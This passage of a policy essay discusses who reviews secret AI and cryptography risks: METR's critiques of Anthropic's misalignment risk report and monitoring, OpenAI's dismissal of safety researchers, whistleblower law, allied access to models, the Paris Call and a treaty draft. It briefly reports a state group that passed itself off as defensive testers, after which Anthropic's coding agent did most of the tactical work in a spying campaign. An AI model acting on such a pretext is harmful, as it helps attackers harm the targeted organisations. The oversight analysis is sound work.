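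Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, finds it ironic that a group formed to give calm advice became a source of speculation. She praises the group and mostly blames commentators who wouldn't wait. The organisers deserve more blame than she gives them. They told readers on the website that 21 leading cryptographers had something to say, but not how serious it was. A sentence saying that the finding threatened no system in use would have calmed many readers.

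CIRG was also reviewing a comparatively easy case. The weaknesses the government announced on 2 December, by contrast, affected systems in use, and there is no public sign that CIRG or any similar group had examined them. CIRG can't demand a finding that a company or agency decides not to send. Its organisers hope to set up an independent non-profit as its successor, but that status wouldn't by itself give the new group a right to see findings.

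### METR's view from inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviews judgements about risk, which are harder to check than a mathematical attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report.

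Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

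Readers therefore learned from METR that the public report had given them too favourable a picture, but they couldn't learn by how much because the examples stayed secret. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's report, so they couldn't establish whether the company had left something out. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say that its comments changed none of their conclusions.

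The terms of outside review then improved. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could still remove private information, but METR could tell readers about the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing information.

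In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR couldn't do this job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Dario Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task.

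Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. The claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to be useful is less convincing, because METR has repeatedly criticised the company in public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February 2026 report, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published this criticism even though it could lose its access to the company, but Anthropic was not obliged to act on it.

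Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Even a more independent evaluator therefore couldn't check a company's claims the way an auditor checks accounts. The verdict rests partly on personal judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence to improve on it. Cryptographers could test CIRG's verdict on the lattice attack because they could see the attack, but other researchers have to trust six people or fewer for METR's verdict.

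### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn about a company by talking to its employees. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and one of them said the reason was his communication with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further details.

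The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. They wrote in the letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from openly disagreeing about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside monitors.

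The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because Korbak may have shared something that company policy forbade while doing what he thought his job required. Someone would have to read the messages and the policy to settle the question, and ABC News mentions no independent body that did. Whoever was right, the remaining employees have learned that talking to an invited evaluator can become an issue in a dismissal, and they may say less next time.

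### Which disclosures the law protects

An employee is sometimes the only person who knows about a deep secret and wants to challenge it. Whistleblowers are unappointed and can't overrule anyone, but they can alert someone who can. California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, also protects whistleblowers whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Since January 2026, developers of frontier models may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and inform directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

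The act's protections have large gaps. They cover reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The act doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators, so it probably wouldn't protect an employee who took a concern only to METR, even if the company had invited METR in. It covers only employees in certain safety roles, which leaves out contractors and an engineer elsewhere in the company who sees the problem.

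The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so it might not cover an employee who believed her company was wrongly hiding an attack on a bank's cipher. California's general whistleblower law might not help her either, since it protects people who report violations of the law, and keeping the attack secret may be legal.

A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would fill part of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal officials or Congress about a failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI, even if the company broke no law. European Union law goes further by protecting some people who speak publicly, for example when they reported a breach through official channels and nobody acted. This protection has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it would not cover a lawful decision to keep a dangerous finding secret.

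Contracts and pay can silence people whom the law would protect. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that could cost them shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists published them.

Government employees may take secret information to an inspector general or the intelligence committees, but they risk prison as well as dismissal if they take it to a newspaper. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, complained through official channels about a surveillance programme he considered wasteful and illegal, and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. Their case collapsed the following year and he pleaded guilty to a minor offence, but by then he had lost his career.

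### What reviewers need from the people they review

| Reviewer | Access to secrets | Pay | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committee | Agencies volunteer information; the committee can also demand it | Congress | Staff need one, members don't |
| Surveillance court | Judges mostly see what the government files | The judiciary | Outside advocates need one, judges don't |
| CIRG | Companies choose what to send | Members have other employers | Not needed for the lattice review |
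| METR | Anthropic grants it and can end it | Mostly donations | Not needed for the Anthropic reviews |
| Employee | Comes with the job | The company | Needed for classified work |

Sagar's worry applies most to access to information. Even judges with lifetime posts and independent pay relied on the government for facts, and they approved surveillance on the basis of incomplete files. METR and CIRG saw private material quickly, but only because Anthropic allowed it. A legislature could give evaluators a legal right to enter a company, inspect its records and question its staff in confidence. The company then couldn't end an inconvenient review, though it could still hide records the evaluators didn't know to ask for.

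Clearances could become a bigger problem for AI. If the NSA's proposed clearance rule took effect, outside reviewers of sensitive cryptography work would probably need a clearance too. The government could then remove a critic from the field by revoking their clearance. American law forbids this kind of retaliation, but the critic would have trouble proving it. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges have mostly refused to examine why a clearance was denied or revoked.

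## Who speaks for people outside the deciding country?

A security clearance comes from one government, and most of the legislators and judges who could review a secret are accountable to the people of one country. But the ciphers and software at issue are used everywhere. A hospital in Dhaka relies on encryption in which American companies found weaknesses. American officials apparently chose when those weaknesses would become public, and neither the hospital's patients nor Bangladesh's parliament had a say.

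### Does everyone affected deserve a vote?

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, defended it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He started from the problem that voters can't democratically decide who belongs to the electorate, because someone must first decide who may vote on that question. Countries have mostly relied on the borders they inherited to settle who can vote. Goodin thought borders roughly approximated the principle, since people who live near one another usually affect one another's interests. That justification is weak for decisions about a cipher used worldwide, because they also affect people far from the country making them.

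Deciding who counts as affected is also hard. Suppose a country votes on whether to warn foreign utilities about a flaw in their pumps. The foreigners stay exposed only if the motion fails, so whether the decision harms them depends on the result, which depends on whether they are allowed to vote. Goodin concluded that the electorate must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

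The main objection is that this would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Almost any national budget could affect foreigners, if only because the legislature might spend the money on a war. Goodin accepted this implication in principle, but no one could run a government that way. Robert Nozick had raised another difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her answer affects all four deeply, but none of them should vote on whom she marries. A company can similarly argue that its rivals have no right to demand its training methods, however much they want them.

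Some philosophers prefer a narrower principle that gives a say only to people whom a government compels to obey. This keeps the electorate manageable, but it leaves out the hospital in Dhaka, because the US government only keeps information from the hospital and doesn't order it to do anything.

Secrecy makes both principles harder to apply, because consulting people may give the secret away. If a government consulted only the dozen countries that use a particular pump, an attacker who saw the list would know which pump to study.

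The objection is much weaker against claims to something less than a vote. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, and Goodin discussed compensating outsiders instead of giving them a vote. A foreign hospital can reasonably ask for a warning, for someone to argue its side, and for damages if a needless delay harms its patients. A legislature can grant all of this in a general rule without naming any particular secret.

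### What allied defenders lose

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models also cut off users in allied countries. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) ask what such countries lose when another government controls their access. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier models, so almost everyone else depends on foreign suppliers. During the shutdown, some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task.

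A ban based on nationality will stop an honest hospital more reliably than an attacker, who can run a model whose weights are public or lie to a commercial provider about their identity or purpose. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group told Anthropic's coding agent that the group was doing defensive tests. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

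A defender who loses access to the best models can fall back on an open one, but it will be weaker. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company network. On average, it reached step 17 of 32, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. The tests measured attack skills, but defenders need similar skills to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

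There is little evidence of harm. Woodward and Rogoyski describe interrupted work but no break-in that the missing models would have prevented. They concede that most successful attacks still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and outdated software. For now, they think a poorer country gets more protection from fixing those than from training its own model.

Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate access in advance, as they do for energy and defence supplies. The country that produces the models would publish its criteria for restricting them, consult its allies first, exempt them where it could and offer a remedy if it cut them off. Developers would set up separate channels so that allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and emergency response teams kept access to a model when the general public lost it. As insurance, dependent countries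 would store an open model's weights at home, with enough chips to run it, and regularly practise switching to it. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for competing at the frontier.

Such a scheme would protect allies without giving them a say, and it would not protect countries outside the alliance. The producing country could also demand concessions from allies in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of a technology partnership with the United States.

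Allies may not trust the promises either. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States for decades. If allies respond to restrictions on AI by building their own frontier models, more organisations will be able to find the same dangerous flaws, and any of them could publish what they find.

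### Researchers shut out of their own work

Foreign researchers who live in the deciding country have a stronger claim to a say than distant users, because its rules bind them directly. They pay its taxes but usually can't vote there. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks, and the clearance rule that the NSA reportedly considered could stop some cryptographers from reading their own writing.

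A researcher who loses access to her own work can't correct a mistake in it or show a future employer what she did. The public may also lose the help of the person who understands the work best. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed the cipher that became AES, which the American government uses to protect its secrets. If the government had classified attacks on AES and cleared only Americans to study them, it would have excluded the cipher's designers.

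Governments have reason to worry that a foreign intelligence service might threaten a researcher's family in her home country. But the danger varies from person to person, and citizens leak secrets too. Barring a researcher from a file protects little if she wrote it and remembers the method. A fairer rule would restrict individuals for stated reasons, warn them before they join a project that they might lose access, and let them appeal.

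A harsh rule may also drive researchers abroad, and they would take what they know with them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

### Alerts and outside testing under the Paris Call

Governments have begun to discuss shared rules. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

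The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states that had signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration stayed open to new supporters, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among the companies that signed. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Two of the companies that signed this promise to share warnings had found weaknesses in encryption, and the government they had told about those weaknesses did not sign.

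The declaration's signatories agreed to share timely information about serious cyber incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include a newly discovered weakness in a cipher. These alerts may be the most useful part of the declaration for a country like Sierra Leone, which has no frontier developer. But the declaration sets no deadline for sending them, and the signatories promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

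The promises on testing are equally loose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets a reluctant company argue that a particular test is inappropriate. The signatories will publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, but the declaration doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

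The declaration also touches on Goodin's substitute for a vote. Policymakers recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". If French law made a developer liable to a hospital in Dhaka for hiding a flaw, the developer would have to consider the hospital's losses before staying silent. But the hospital could sue only if it discovered that the developer had known about the flaw, so liability would work best alongside a date on which the secrecy ends.

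### The Manchester Compact and the United Nations

Britain wants to take international rules on AI to the G20 group of major economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the plan on 30 November and called it the Manchester Compact. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

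Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block any disclosure duty it disliked. Most countries, including Bangladesh, are not members in their own right. The compact is still a proposal, and negotiators would have to decide whether "disclosure of risks" requires a government to admit that it is withholding a finding.

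The United Nations would include far more of the people affected. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). But the UN's 193 member states are represented by their governments, some of which never won a free election. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with 1.4 billion. The Assembly's resolutions are generally not binding. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them.

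### A treaty against some kinds of research

A more drastic option is to stop people from acquiring some dangerous knowledge in the first place. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would do this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. They believe even a 10 per cent chance of that justifies a halt that might last decades.

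The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². These limits would not stay effective for long by themselves, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² after about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors.

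The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing any research that the treaty's technical body prohibited. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would control the treaty. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Every member country would send a representative to the division that draws the line between permitted and prohibited research. Researchers could ask the division where the line was, an option the NSA did not offer Hellman in the 1970s. In an emergency, the technical body's head could move the line immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days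 unless the Council approved it.

The United States and China contain only about a fifth of the world's people, and people in China can't vote out their government. Countries that refused to join an agreement could still be subject to it, because as a last resort its members could use cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes to stop AI development there.

Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right about the danger, the all-affected principle gives them some support, since a country building such a system would be risking other people's lives without asking them. But the same principle counts against a Council on which most of those people have no vote.

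### Who would inspect, and what would stay secret?

American and Chinese officials would do much of the inspecting. They would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and approve each monitored training run in writing. Any member could request a surprise inspection of another. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and each country could be inspected up to 20 times a year. But the Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites.

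Scher's 2026 study of how to verify limits on research leaves open who the inspectors should be, which Scher considers mainly a political question. The study lists 28 methods, including review of papers before publication, monitoring software on researchers' work computers and sting operations. Inspectors could also search homes and offices under international warrants, which might need approval from a judge appointed with the host country's consent. A less intrusive method would have an AI system read a company's code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would never see the rest. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects.

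The inspections would create new secrets. Inspectors would learn how companies train their models and where governments keep their chips, and the treaty would require them to pass on only what was relevant. A scientist who discovered a prohibited method by accident would report it through a secure channel, and officials would try to stop it from spreading. The technical body would give everything it learned to the United States and China, but other members might receive only summaries of its tests on models. The US and Chinese governments could therefore learn a Dutch company's methods without the Dutch parliament being told.

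Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This argument depends on superintelligence being a realistic prospect, and someone who doubts that will see little to justify a large surveillance system.

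### Can anyone but a national government enforce a rule?

Many people doubt that any international arrangement could work, because states have the courts, police and licences that enforcement requires. The June order forced two models off the market, whereas the Paris Call has no penalties. Even the draft treaty relies on each member to set up a domestic agency and punish its own researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has let members demand surprise inspections since 1997, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

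Cheating would also be hard to detect. Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, a government would need only chips to cheat. A country that kept its promises could then fall behind one that didn't. National governments are also easier to hold to account, at least in democracies, where voters can remove a president but not the head of an international technical body.

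This is a good argument for leaving enforcement mainly to national governments, but their power largely stops at their borders. The US government can restrain Anthropic but not a laboratory in Hangzhou that finds the same flaw. Shared authority can also work when states give up enough of their own power, as in the EU, where the AI Office enforces one set of rules for the largest models across 27 countries.

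A national law can protect foreigners even without a treaty. A legislature could require companies to warn foreign utilities at the same time as domestic ones, let the foreign utilities sue if a warning came too late, and appoint someone to argue for users abroad whenever a reviewer considered extending the secrecy. Foreigners still couldn't vote against a government that repealed the law, but they could use the country's courts to enforce it until then.

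Warning more people makes a leak more likely. If a government told 12 foreign agencies about a flaw, and each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. The government could limit the damage by telling most agencies only which equipment to disconnect or replace, and giving details of the flaw only to those who had to write the repair.
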